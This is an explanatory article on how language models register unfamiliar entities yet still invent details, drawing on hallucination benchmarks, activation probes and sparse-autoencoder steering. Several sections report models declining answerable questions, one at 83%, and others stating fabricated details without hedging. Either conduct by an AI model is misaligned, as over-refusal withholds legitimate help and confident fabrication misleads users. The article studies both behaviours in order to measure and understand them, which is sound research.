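# Knowledge-boundary awareness in language models: why a model can register that an entity is unfamiliar and still invent details about it

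## What it means for an entity to be unfamiliar to a language model

Allan Peiper is a former professional cyclist born in the Australian state of Victoria. A language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. If someone asks a model where Peiper was born, the reply depends partly on how much that writing contained about him, and partly on what the model does when the writing contained little or nothing. Research on knowledge-boundary awareness concerns the second part. The knowledge boundary is the line between what a model can reliably recall from training and what it cannot. Researchers want to know whether anything inside the model distinguishes the two, and whether that distinction affects what the model writes.

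A model asked about Peiper can reply in four ways. It can write "Victoria", which is right, or "Brisbane" with nothing to support it, which is a fabrication. It can also write "Australia", which is true but less specific, or abstain by saying it has no information about him. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026), whose test set includes the Peiper example, names the less specific reply after the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the occasion requires but assert only what they have grounds for.

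A correct reply can still be a fabrication, so it doesn't show whether the model recalled the fact or made it up. If the prompt mentions that Peiper is Australian, a model with no record of him still has a fair chance of correctly guessing that he comes from Victoria, because many Australians do.

### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common surname may take up one token and a rare one two or three. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of "Peiper" can take in the fact that "Allan" came before it. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately.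 Both parts add their output to the vector that is already there:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

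where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token, either the most probable one or a random draw from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the whole procedure.

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible next tokens always add up to one, so some token has to follow "Allan Peiper was born in". A model with no information about Peiper may spread its probability thinly over many towns, but if the software picks the most probable token, it can still output the top-ranked town. An abstention is also a string of tokens, so under this rule the model can begin one only if its first token is more probable than those that begin place names.

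### Reading activations and changing them

A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, and most of the research below involves reading or changing them. Reading the residual stream at one position shows what information is available there to later layers, but not whether any of them use it. Comparing successive layers shows at which layer a property first becomes readable. The model may have computed that property elsewhere, because attention can move information from one position to another.

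Researchers usually look for a distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names in a model's activations by training a probe, a small classifier, on them. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of the activation values and converts it into a probability that the name is familiar. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the distinction in an easily extractable form, but it doesn't show that the model itself extracts it.

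Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random familiar name above a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUROC doesn't establish that the probe detects familiarity, because the two groups of names may differ in other ways. If the unfamiliar names also have odd spellings, for example, a probe that detects only spelling will score very well.

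A probe's weights define a direction in activation space along which a property varies. Subtracting the average activation for unfamiliar names from the average for familiar ones gives another candidate direction. A direction separates the two groups, but fame, frequency and ordinary spelling may all vary along nearly the same one. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide directions without needing labels. An SAE is a second, smaller network trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. SAE latents can reveal a distinction that nobody thought to test for, but the name a researcher gives a latent (such as "unknown person") is a guess based on the texts that activate it.

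Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of some direction to its residual stream as it runs, which changes the activations, and observing the output. If the output changes, the direction can influence the model's computation. This doesn't show that it does so on ordinary prompts, and the evidence for that is weaker when the added vector is larger, because a large enough vector moves the activations outside any range that natural text produces.

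### Readable, used and governing

These tools support three claims of different strength, and people who write about models "knowing what they don't know" often run them together.

The weakest claim is that some probe can detect from a model's activations whether a name is familiar. This is probably true at least sometimes, because the model has processed familiar names many times and unfamiliar ones hardly at all.

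To support the further claim that the model uses the information, an experimenter has to change the signal and show that something downstream changes as a result. Steering does this crudely, and interchange is a more careful test. In interchange, the experimenter copies an internal value from a run on a familiar name into a matched run on an unfamiliar one, so that the value comes from natural text.

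The strongest claim is that the signal governs the answer, so that across ordinary prompts unfamiliarity normally leads the model to abstain or say something more general. A model can use the signal without it being strong enough to change the answer. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that for a familiar cyclist the best place name scores 14 and the best opening of an abstention scores 9, and that unfamiliarity narrows this gap from 5 to 3. Removing the signal would change the scores, so the model uses it. But a gap of 3 still makes the place name about twenty times as probable as the abstention (exp 3 ≈ 20), so the model will most likely give a birthplace with or without the signal.

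### Four definitions of "unfamiliar"

All of this presupposes a way of sorting entities into familiar and unfamiliar, and the literature has at least four.

An entity can be defined as unfamiliar to a model if its name is rare in or absent from the model's training text. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, searched Dolma, an open collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, and counted a concept as rare if it had at most 15 exact matches and as common if it had at least 500. This definition comes closest to what "unfamiliar" ought to mean, but few developers publish the training text needed to apply it. Among the models they tested, Jung and Gonen identify only OLMo-7B as trained on the version of Dolma they searched; for the others, the counts are estimates. An exact-match search also can't distinguish between people who share a name, so it counts mentions of all of them.

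When a model's training corpus is unavailable, researchers can use an entity's popularity to estimate how often it appears there. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) sorted Wikipedia pages into ten bins by harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a page from all the others. They assumed that central pages cover things that appear often in training data. This method works for closed models, but it is less direct evidence of what a particular model has read than the corpus itself would be.

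Experimenters can instead invent the entity. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names into "Battle for Wagner" and "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded any result that appeared in Dolma. Bang and colleagues mixed existing species names to get animals such as "Penapis lusitanica". Because these entities don't exist, any detail the model supplies about them is false, and nobody has to look up the right answer. But made-up names may differ from real ones in more than familiarity. Two people rated a sample for Jung and Gonen and found the invented entities about as plausible as rare real ones but clearly less specific.

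The last definition is based on performance. An experimenter asks the model several factual questions about a real entity and classifies the entity as unknown if the model fails them. This measures what the model can do and requires no access to the corpus. But the result depends on which questions the experimenter picks and how hard they are. The definition also risks making research circular, because if entities are classified as unknown when the model fails questions about them, it is not a new finding that models give wrong answers about unknown entities.

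The four can give different results for Peiper. Suppose the training text contains several hundred race reports that list him among the finishers, and little else about him. He is then familiar by corpus count, but may not be by popularity if few other pages link to his. He is not invented. A model trained on those reports might answer correctly that he was a cyclist but fail on his birthplace and year of birth, so the result of the performance test would depend on which questions were asked.

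A made-up Australian name used in place of his can have the opposite problem, because a real person may well have that name. Srinivas and colleagues looked up a sample of their names in The Pile, the training corpus of the models they studied. The median real entity appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented one between 0 and 2 times. The invented names were therefore mostly rare or absent in the training data, but some did appear in it.

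### How models behave when asked

Invented names give the cleanest measure of fabrication. Jung and Gonen asked six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters about more than 60,000 non-existent terms and entities. The models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The rate varied much more between models, from 7.3% across all questions for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The table gives the percentage of replies without abstention on a subset of about a thousand invented entities, for a few of the models they tested.

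| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.0 | 23.9 | 16.0 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost never treated an invented entity as real when asked whether it existed, but gave it a location four times out of five. The model seems to have information about unfamiliarity that it uses for one kind of answer but not another. This isn't proof, because a model that answered no to every "does X exist?" question would produce the same low figure without recognising anything. Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with common real ones, averaging over question types, and found that many models abstained more often on the invented ones. But the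 models that abstained most on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B, also abstained more than other models on real ones.

Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, Jung and Gonen found that abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those on rare concepts, and at 0.322 with those on common ones. Invented names are therefore a reasonable substitute for obscure real names when ranking models, but the correlation is weaker evidence that the same thing is happening inside a model in both cases.

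Size doesn't reliably help. The table shows Llama getting worse from 8 to 70 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 went from 16.1% to 43.1% on location questions between its 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also did badly. Jung and Gonen report that AbstentionBench, a collection of many kinds of unanswerable question, likewise showed that training for reasoning degrades abstention. By contrast, increasing gpt-oss-20b's reasoning to the medium setting lowered its rate from 80.4% to 67.5%, excluding runs that hit the token limit before giving an answer.

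Much of the variation seems to come from how readily a model answers rather than how much it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the entity accurately 38.8% of the time, but Gemma fabricated in 58.7% of cases and Llama in only 30.0%, because Llama abstained more often. Models can also abstain too often. When Bang and colleagues asked short questions whose answers were on Wikipedia, Llama-3.1-8B declined 83% of them, while GPT-4o declined 4% and got 45% of the rest wrong. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B abstained on every question that called for abstention, but also on 36% of those it should have answered. The trade-off is not fixed, though, since Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions that called for it and on only about 6% of the others.

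A model can decline to answer and still fabricate something in the same reply. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had declined to describe an invented concept, and found that 17% of the replies contained a false claim about a related concept.

Most of those models are one or two generations old. For the newest ones the best evidence comes from AA-Omniscience, a set of expert-level factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, gave models no search tools and told them to answer only if confident. (Why this instruction matters, and why ordinary scoring rewards guessing, belongs with training.) They define the hallucination rate as

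hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. It isn't the share of all answers that are wrong, and press reports easily confuse the two. At the launch in November 2025, GPT-5 at its high setting had a rate of 81%, with 39% of questions correct.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that drops questions that had become too easy, reports hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The hallucination rate is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (percent correct minus percent incorrect) of 46. These rounded figures imply that Fable answers about 22% of questions incorrectly, a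 hallucination rate of roughly 70%. The same calculation for Carbon gives about 59% correct and 5% incorrect. Fable, the most knowledgeable model on the list, therefore still answers most of the questions it can't get right, while the somewhat less knowledgeable Carbon declines most of them. A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much, either. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a model with only a billion parameters.

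These are difficult factual questions, many of them about well-known things, so they are only indirect evidence about unfamiliar entities. Longer conversations about specialised material are harder still. *HalluHard* (2026) identifies niche facts as one of two settings where fabrication is most common. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, of about 60% without web search and 30% with it.

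Fabrications do more damage because readers can't reliably recognize them by their wording. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models, once in full and once with the main referent removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Most of these were plain statements, and only 2.1% of wrong answers used words like "definitely". Hedges appeared more often in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), but the wording predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56, barely better than guessing.

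The experiment tested missing referents rather than unfamiliar ones, which limits how far the 75.3% figure applies to someone like Peiper. The fully specified questions are a closer comparison, and the models hedged 22.3% of their wrong answers to those.

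## How activations separate familiar from unfamiliar entities

Before a model answers, its activations indicate whether the name in the prompt was common or rare in the training text. They are much more informative about this than the answer's wording is about whether the answer is wrong.

Research on entity familiarity grew out of work on self-assessment and truth in language models. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that models can largely predict whether they know the answer to a question. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) describes a classifier trained on activations to predict whether a statement is true. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces a probe for entities. The probe uses only the model's internal representation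 of an entity, and its score correlates with how accurately the model answers common questions about that entity.

### Measuring familiarity step by step

The experimenter starts with two lists of names, one the model should know and one it shouldn't, and puts each name into the same question, such as "Who is Allan Peiper? Answer in one sentence." Only the name changes, so any consistent difference in the activations has to come from the names.

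The experimenter then runs the model once over each prompt, without letting it answer, and saves the activations at one token position. One option is the last token of the name, called the entity point, which is the first position where the model has the whole name. Another is the last token of the prompt, called the prompt point, which comes several tokens later and is where the model computes the first word of its answer. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found slightly better separation at the entity point but took his main results from the prompt point. At the entity point, a rare string of letters can disturb the activations whether or not the model has any information about the person.

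Next comes the probe. From the saved vector h it computes

p(familiar) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where fitting sets the weights w and the offset b. The residual-stream vectors in Brzezinka's models contain between 1,536 and 4,096 numbers, and he compared 84 names at a time. With so many weights and so few names, a probe can fit almost any labels perfectly, including random ones, so its score means something only on names left out of the fitting. Brzezinka fitted each probe on four fifths of the names, scored it on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every name had served as a test case.

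Researchers usually report the score from the best layer, which can also inflate results, because a model with 60 layers offers 60 chances of a lucky score. To measure this effect, Brzezinka shuffled the labels and reran the procedure thousands of times, picking the best layer again each time. The shuffled labels gave an average AUROC of about 0.65, and one run in twenty exceeded a threshold of 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the model and the method. A real result has to beat that threshold rather than the usual chance level of 0.5. He also chose the layer using half of the names and scored it on the other half.

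Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) explains in *Before the Word* that researchers proposed control tasks to separate what a probe can fit through its own capacity from what the representation contains.

### Concentrated and spread-out activity

Brzezinka also tried two measures that need no fitted weights. His starting intuition was that recalling something about a known entity should involve a compact set of neurons, while making something up should spread activity more widely. For the activations a_i inside one feed-forward network, he calculated each neuron's share of the total squared activity,

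p_i = a_i² / Σ_j a_j²

and from those shares the inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the entropy S:

IPR = Σ_i p_i²  and  S = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

When activity is concentrated in a few neurons, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is high and the entropy is low. The reciprocal, 1/IPR, can be read as the effective number of active neurons.

| Activations | Shares | IPR | Effective number of neurons | Entropy |
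| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1, −1, 1 | 0.75, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| 2, 2, 1, −1 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 1.19 |

All four neurons are active in both rows, and only the distribution of activity differs. The same holds in real models, where a minority of neurons always accounts for most of the activity. The measures detect a difference in how concentrated the activity is for familiar and unfamiliar names.

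A handful of neurons in a language model can have enormous values on almost any input. These would dominate both measures, so Brzezinka first clipped the top 1% of values. On his smallest model, the best layer under each of four clipping rules had an entropy score between 0.89 and 0.94, with his own rule giving the highest. But the choice of rule affected which layer best showed the difference. The layer that was best under his rule fell to 0.51, about the level of guessing, when he clipped the top 5% instead.

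Brzezinka calls these measures unsupervised because their formulas use no labels, but choosing a layer and one of the two measures still requires labelled names. He also reports the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so a high score shows that the two groups differ in dispersion but doesn't by itself show which group is more dispersed.

### Four Polish models

Bielik is a family of Polish language models. Brzezinka tested four of them, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. In each domain he used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. The famous athletes include the footballer Robert Lewandowski, the obscure ones include lower-league players, and the invented ones are names like "Roman Lewandowicz".

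The better dispersion measure separated famous athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.946 to 0.984, depending on the model, and the probe reached 0.990 to 1.000. When Brzezinka chose the layer using separate names, dispersion still scored 0.93 to 0.97 and the probe 0.98 to 0.99. Results in the other three domains were about as good. The probe came close to its maximum about a fifth of the way through the layers and stayed there, so information about whether an entity is familiar is available for most of the computation.

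Output probabilities separate familiar from unfamiliar entities less well than activations do. Brzezinka also measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible first words, and this measure separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.83.

A probe fitted to one kind of entity usually works on another. Probes transferred between athletes, writers and musicians scored 0.985 to 0.998. Transfers involving cities were sometimes much worse, with a low of 0.637 when Brzezinka applied a probe fitted on cities to athletes. But the prompts for cities asked "what is" rather than "who is". When he reran cities and writers with a neutral question, "What do you know about...?", probes fitted on writers separated famous from invented cities almost perfectly. Probes fitted on cities scored only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers, a gap he could not fully explain. A few words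 in the prompt template can shift the activations enough to make an otherwise accurate probe unreliable.

Each comparison involved only 84 names, and Brzezinka advises against interpreting differences of less than about 0.05 between models. Famous names are also easy to distinguish from invented ones. When even the smallest model scores near the maximum, the test can't show whether larger models detect finer differences in familiarity.

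### Degrees of familiarity

In a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) built a more finely graded test. He sorted 1,200 real Polish people and places into ten equal groups within each domain, based on yearly Polish Wikipedia page views, and added 240 invented names. He tested twelve models from four families. Bielik is Polish from the start, while PLLuM's developers continued training existing models on Polish text. Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3 are multilingual, with no particular emphasis on Polish.

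A probe separated real from invented names in all four model families, with an AUROC of 0.859 to 0.934 for the largest model in each. The families differed much more in how they scored the real names. Brzezinka compared these scores with page views using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation, averaged over the four domains, ranged from 0.35 to 0.57 in the Bielik models and from 0.28 to 0.36 in PLLuM. It never exceeded 0.11 in Gemma-4 or Qwen3.

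Exposure to Polish text explains the gap better than model size does. Brzezinka compared two PLLuM models with the models their developers had started from, which had the same architecture, size and tokenizer. The correlation rose from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in its Polish descendant, and from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in its descendant. These two pairs are stronger evidence than the comparison of twelve models, because models in one family share most of their training, which makes the twelve closer to four independent cases. The correlation also rose with size within Bielik, but in Qwen3 it rose only from 0.08 to 0.11 between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters.

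Gemma-4's activations may contain information about fame despite a low correlation. Brzezinka fitted each probe to separate the most popular real names from invented ones, and such a probe can succeed by detecting anything that real names have in common. When he instead fitted probes to separate famous from obscure real names from his first study, they averaged 0.94 on both Gemma-4 models. Those names came from the two extremes of fame, which are easier to separate than neighbouring tenths of a popularity ranking.

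The follow-up also tested whether the signal depends on the language of the question. Brzezinka left each name alone, changed "Kim jest...?" to "Who is...?", and applied a probe fitted in one language to prompts in the other. On famous against invented names, the probes kept 96 to 101% of their original AUROC in six Bielik and Gemma-4 models. (A figure above 100% means that a probe did slightly better in the other language.)

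However, the probes had already seen those names in the first language. On new names, the Bielik probes kept 98 to 100% and the Gemma-4 probes only 74 to 93%. The names also stayed in Polish, so the test shows that the question's language matters little, but not whether a model recognises the same person under a translated name. English questions did not improve the signal in Gemma-4, which suggests that it has trouble with the Polish entities rather than with reading Polish.

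### Could the probe be detecting odd names?

Invented names may contain unusual letter combinations or break into more tokens than real ones, so these scores could partly reflect spelling.

To control for name length, Brzezinka chose invented names about as long as the famous ones and tested how well token count alone could separate the two groups. For athletes, token count scored 0.68 with the tokenizer of the two smaller Bielik models and 0.61 with that of the two larger ones. For writers and musicians, it did no better than chance, yet the activations separated those groups just as well.

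Removing the invented names is a stronger control. The table gives the AUROC of the better dispersion measure for each pair of athlete groups.

| Bielik model | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 |
| 7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 |

Dispersion separates famous from obscure athletes at 0.97 to 1.00, just as well as it separates famous athletes from invented ones. In the two larger models, token count separates famous from obscure athletes at close to chance (0.52), so length can't explain the result. The oddness of invented strings can't explain it either, because the famous and obscure athletes all have real Polish names.

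The last column shows that the confound is still present to some degree. The models presumably have almost no information about obscure or invented athletes, so a pure measure of familiarity should score about 0.5. Dispersion scores 0.70 to 0.82 and the probe scores 0.82 to 0.91. Some of the excess over 0.5 may reflect real familiarity, since the obscure athletes exist and a few may appear in the training text, but some probably comes from the names themselves. Brzezinka treats the dispersion figures as an upper limit on what surface form contributes.

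This affects how to interpret the follow-up, in which most of the real names are not famous. There, dispersion scored only 0.66 to 0.75 at separating real names from invented ones, while the probe scored 0.86 to 0.93. Dispersion's lower score may reflect familiarity more faithfully, because many of the real names are unfamiliar too. The probe's advantage may come partly from how the names are spelled. A simple classifier that uses only short runs of letters, without a language model, scored 0.786. The probe beats it by 0.07 for Qwen3-14B and by 0.15 for Bielik-11B, but Brzezinka does not claim that the probe's score is fully independent of spelling.

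Changing the model while keeping the names fixed gives further evidence. Brzezinka ran Gemma-4 on the same lists as Bielik. Dispersion separated famous from invented cities and writers at 0.92 to 1.00, but athletes and musicians at only 0.66 to 0.87. Many of the famous athletes and musicians are little known outside Poland. Of the 42 famous athletes, one Gemma-4 model answered correctly every time about only three, and the other about only seven. A signal that came from odd spelling should not have weakened on the names Gemma-4 had trouble with. The two families split names into tokens differently, so some doubt remains. The PLLuM comparison avoids this problem because each model and its predecessor receive identical tokens. Extra Polish training still made the scores follow popularity more closely.

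Better invented names would also help. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, generated unfamiliar place names such as "Eustapor" to match the bigram distribution of statements about places from well-known fiction. They used the names to test how easily a model's judgements of truth shift, but the same matching would suit a familiarity probe. Brzezinka suggests using real entities that appeared only after a model's training ended, which would be unfamiliar without needing invented names.

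### Recognising an entity and knowing the fact

Lewandowski's name may have appeared thousands of times in a model's training data without the model reliably recalling which titles he won. Brzezinka measured both name familiarity and factual recall for the same 42 famous athletes. He sampled five answers about each athlete from every Bielik model and used another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, to judge them. The strict standard required all five answers to be correct.

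The 1.5-billion-parameter model met this standard for none of the 42 athletes, although its activations separated them from invented ones almost perfectly. The larger models met it for 2, 10 and 19. Many failing answers identified the athlete correctly but added something false, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won. The strict judge could also fail an answer because the length limit cut it off. Under a more lenient standard, which allowed truncation and harmless omissions but not invented major achievements, the four models passed for 6, 16, 24 and 33 athletes. Both sets of figures depend on a single family of judges, but judging errors are unlikely to explain such a steep rise with model size.

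Familiarity was therefore near its measurable maximum in a model that couldn't give even one athlete's details correctly five times in a row. Brzezinka then tested whether the activations could separate the famous athletes that a model described reliably from those it didn't, and they mostly couldn't. Across the eight settings with enough athletes in both groups, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.93, and in three of them it did no better than a probe fitted to shuffled labels. The highest score, for the 11-billion-parameter model, is based on only nine athletes with unreliable answers. He reads it as a hint that some information about correctness may be present.

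Familiarity and accuracy do rise together over a wider range of fame. In the follow-up, 6% of Bielik-11B's answers were correct for the least viewed tenth of entities, compared with 68% for the most viewed tenth. The model's familiarity score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and domain. Low scores predict wrong answers much more reliably than high scores predict correct ones.

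*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model asked for the city where Barack Obama was born may answer "Chicago" because the two names often appear together in its training text. In the paper's example, the same association produces a correct answer when the question is where he studied. The model draws on information about Obama in both cases, so the process need not look unfamiliar when the answer is wrong.

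To separate errors driven by an association with the subject from ordinary guesses, Cheang and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the subject's name and measured how much its output probabilities changed. They classed an error as driven by an association if the change exceeded the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B answered 3,506 of 12,293 prompts correctly. Of its errors, 1,406 were driven by associations and 7,381 were unassociated.

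Probes on the model's internal states separated errors not driven by associations from correct answers with scores of 0.91 to 0.93, but scored only 0.58 to 0.69 on errors driven by associations. The errors were sorted by attention, so a probe based on attention would show some difference because of the sorting alone. But a probe that reads only the subject's own representation also dropped, from 0.91 to 0.65.

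Much of what these probes detect may be the subject's popularity. Wikipedia page views alone, without access to the model, separated unassociated errors from correct answers with a score of 0.87, but were useless for separating association-driven errors from correct answers (0.48). Association-driven errors, which the probes mostly miss, are more common for popular subjects. In the least popular group, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were association-driven errors. In the most popular group, the figures were 34% and 14%, so about three in ten errors were association-driven.

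### Facts a model can rank but doesn't produce

A different line of research finds information in the activations about the answer itself. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by its ability to rank answers. They collect correct and incorrect answers to one question, score each answer, and calculate

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

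The scores can come from the probabilities the model gives to answers, from asking it whether an answer is true, or from a probe on its activations as it processes the question and answer together. Under this definition, the model has hidden knowledge if the probe gives a higher K than every method based on output probabilities.

The tests covered three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe's K was higher in every case. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

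One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The correct answer had the higher output probability in only three of the eight comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer. The probe ranked both correct answers above all the wrong ones, but its top score was 0.465, so applying a threshold of 0.5 to each answer separately would have rejected even the correct ones. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated it.

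This is close to the reverse of the Bielik result, where a model registers that Lewandowski is familiar but may have no correct detail to give. In the Volvo case, Gemma's activations carry information that favours the correct detail, but the model still writes a different one. A familiarity probe reads only the question and can't indicate which answer is right, while the probe used by Gekhman and colleagues has to receive the right answer as one of the candidates. The success of the Gekhman probe shows that the model's activations can help to recognise a fact, which is a weaker ability than recalling it.

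### Familiarity signals in models that always answer

The Bielik models' answers show almost no sign of the familiarity signal. Brzezinka examined 2,520 sampled answers about athletes, two thirds of them about obscure or invented ones, and found two abstentions and one hedge. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged abstention, but neither that wording nor a size of around 12 billion parameters rules it out. Gemma-4-12B received the same prompts and abstained in all five samples for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes, 24 of the 42 invented ones and 7 of the 42 famous ones.

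Even in Gemma-4-12B, abstention depends on more than familiarity. On the follow-up's larger set of names, it abstained in 52 to 64% of answers about real people, depending on profession, but in only 3% of answers about real cities. Yet the separation between famous and invented cities was among the clearest in its activations. Brzezinka suggests that Gemma-4 has a separate tendency to be cautious about biographies, which would not stop it from describing a village it has no information about.

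## Entity-recognition features and whether the model uses them

Probes can detect the familiarity signal, but only changing it can show whether it affects the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) changed two SAE latents in Google's Gemma 2. Turning up one made the model abstain when asked about a famous basketball player, and turning up the other made it invent details about a player who doesn't exist. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reproduced the strong effect on abstention but found that it almost disappears when the latent stays within the range of values that ordinary prompts produce.

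### Finding the latents

Ferrando and colleagues took basketball players, movies, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with between 7,487 and 10,895 entities of each type. They also collected attributes of each entity, such as a player's birthplace and teams or a song's artist and album. They gave Gemma 2 sentences to complete, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and checked the completions against the database. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded entities with exactly one right answer.

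This is the performance-based definition of unfamiliarity. Ferrando and colleagues accept that it will mislabel some entities, because they needed only a reasonable separation between the two groups.

The latents came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2. Each SAE approximates the residual-stream vector x as

x ≈ b + Σ_j a_j d_j

where d_j is the fixed direction belonging to latent j, b is a constant, and a_j is the latent's activation. Ferrando and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the entity's name. For each latent they then calculated

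s_unknown = share of unknown entities on which it is active − share of known entities on which it is active

and the same difference with the sign reversed, s_known. To take made-up figures, a latent that is active on 60% of unknown entities and 5% of known ones has an s_unknown of 0.55.

A latent could score well on movies by responding to a quirk of movie titles. To find more general latents, the experimenters scored each one separately on every type of entity and ranked them by their lowest score. They also dropped latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text. The top-ranked latent on each score became the "known-entity latent" and the "unknown-entity latent". In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they are in layers 13 and 15 of 26. The best separation scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off.

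The unknown-entity latent is active on an invented player, Wilson Brown, and on slightly altered names and titles such as "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". Odd spelling could explain the activation on "Joordan" but not on "20 Angry Men", which consists of ordinary words.

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on 283 real songs released after the training data ended, though a few of the titles may match older songs. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the unknown-entity latent was active on 53% of the songs and the known-entity latent on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and 76% and 13% for the equivalent latents in Llama 3.1 8B. As expected, the unknown-entity latent was active more often than the known-entity latent in all three models, but in Gemma it missed almost half of the songs.

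Familiar names are also easier to predict. "James" is a likely token after "LeBron", so a latent might respond to how predictable a token is rather than to the entity. Across a large sample of web text, the correlation between the latents' activations and the probability of the current token was at most 0.07 in all three models. This control is weaker than it looks because, in the smaller Gemma model, each latent is inactive on more than 99% of tokens, so its activation can hardly correlate strongly with a probability that varies across all of them. Tokens that activate the unknown-entity latents do tend to have somewhat lower probabilities.

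### Steering a chat model with latents from its base model

Developers train a base model to continue text, then train it on example conversations to make a chat model. Google's further training of Gemma 2 included examples that encourage the model to abstain rather than fabricate. Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base model but steered the chat model, because it abstains often enough to measure.

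They added a latent's direction, multiplied by α, at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the question. They set α between 400 and 550, which made the added vector about twice as long as the vector already there. The unmodified model abstained on some of 100 questions about unknown entities, and adding the unknown-entity latent made it abstain on nearly all of them, whatever the type of entity. Adding the known-entity latent reduced abstention only slightly, but it did change some answers. For example, the unmodified model abstained when asked about Wilson Brown, while the steered model made up an answer.

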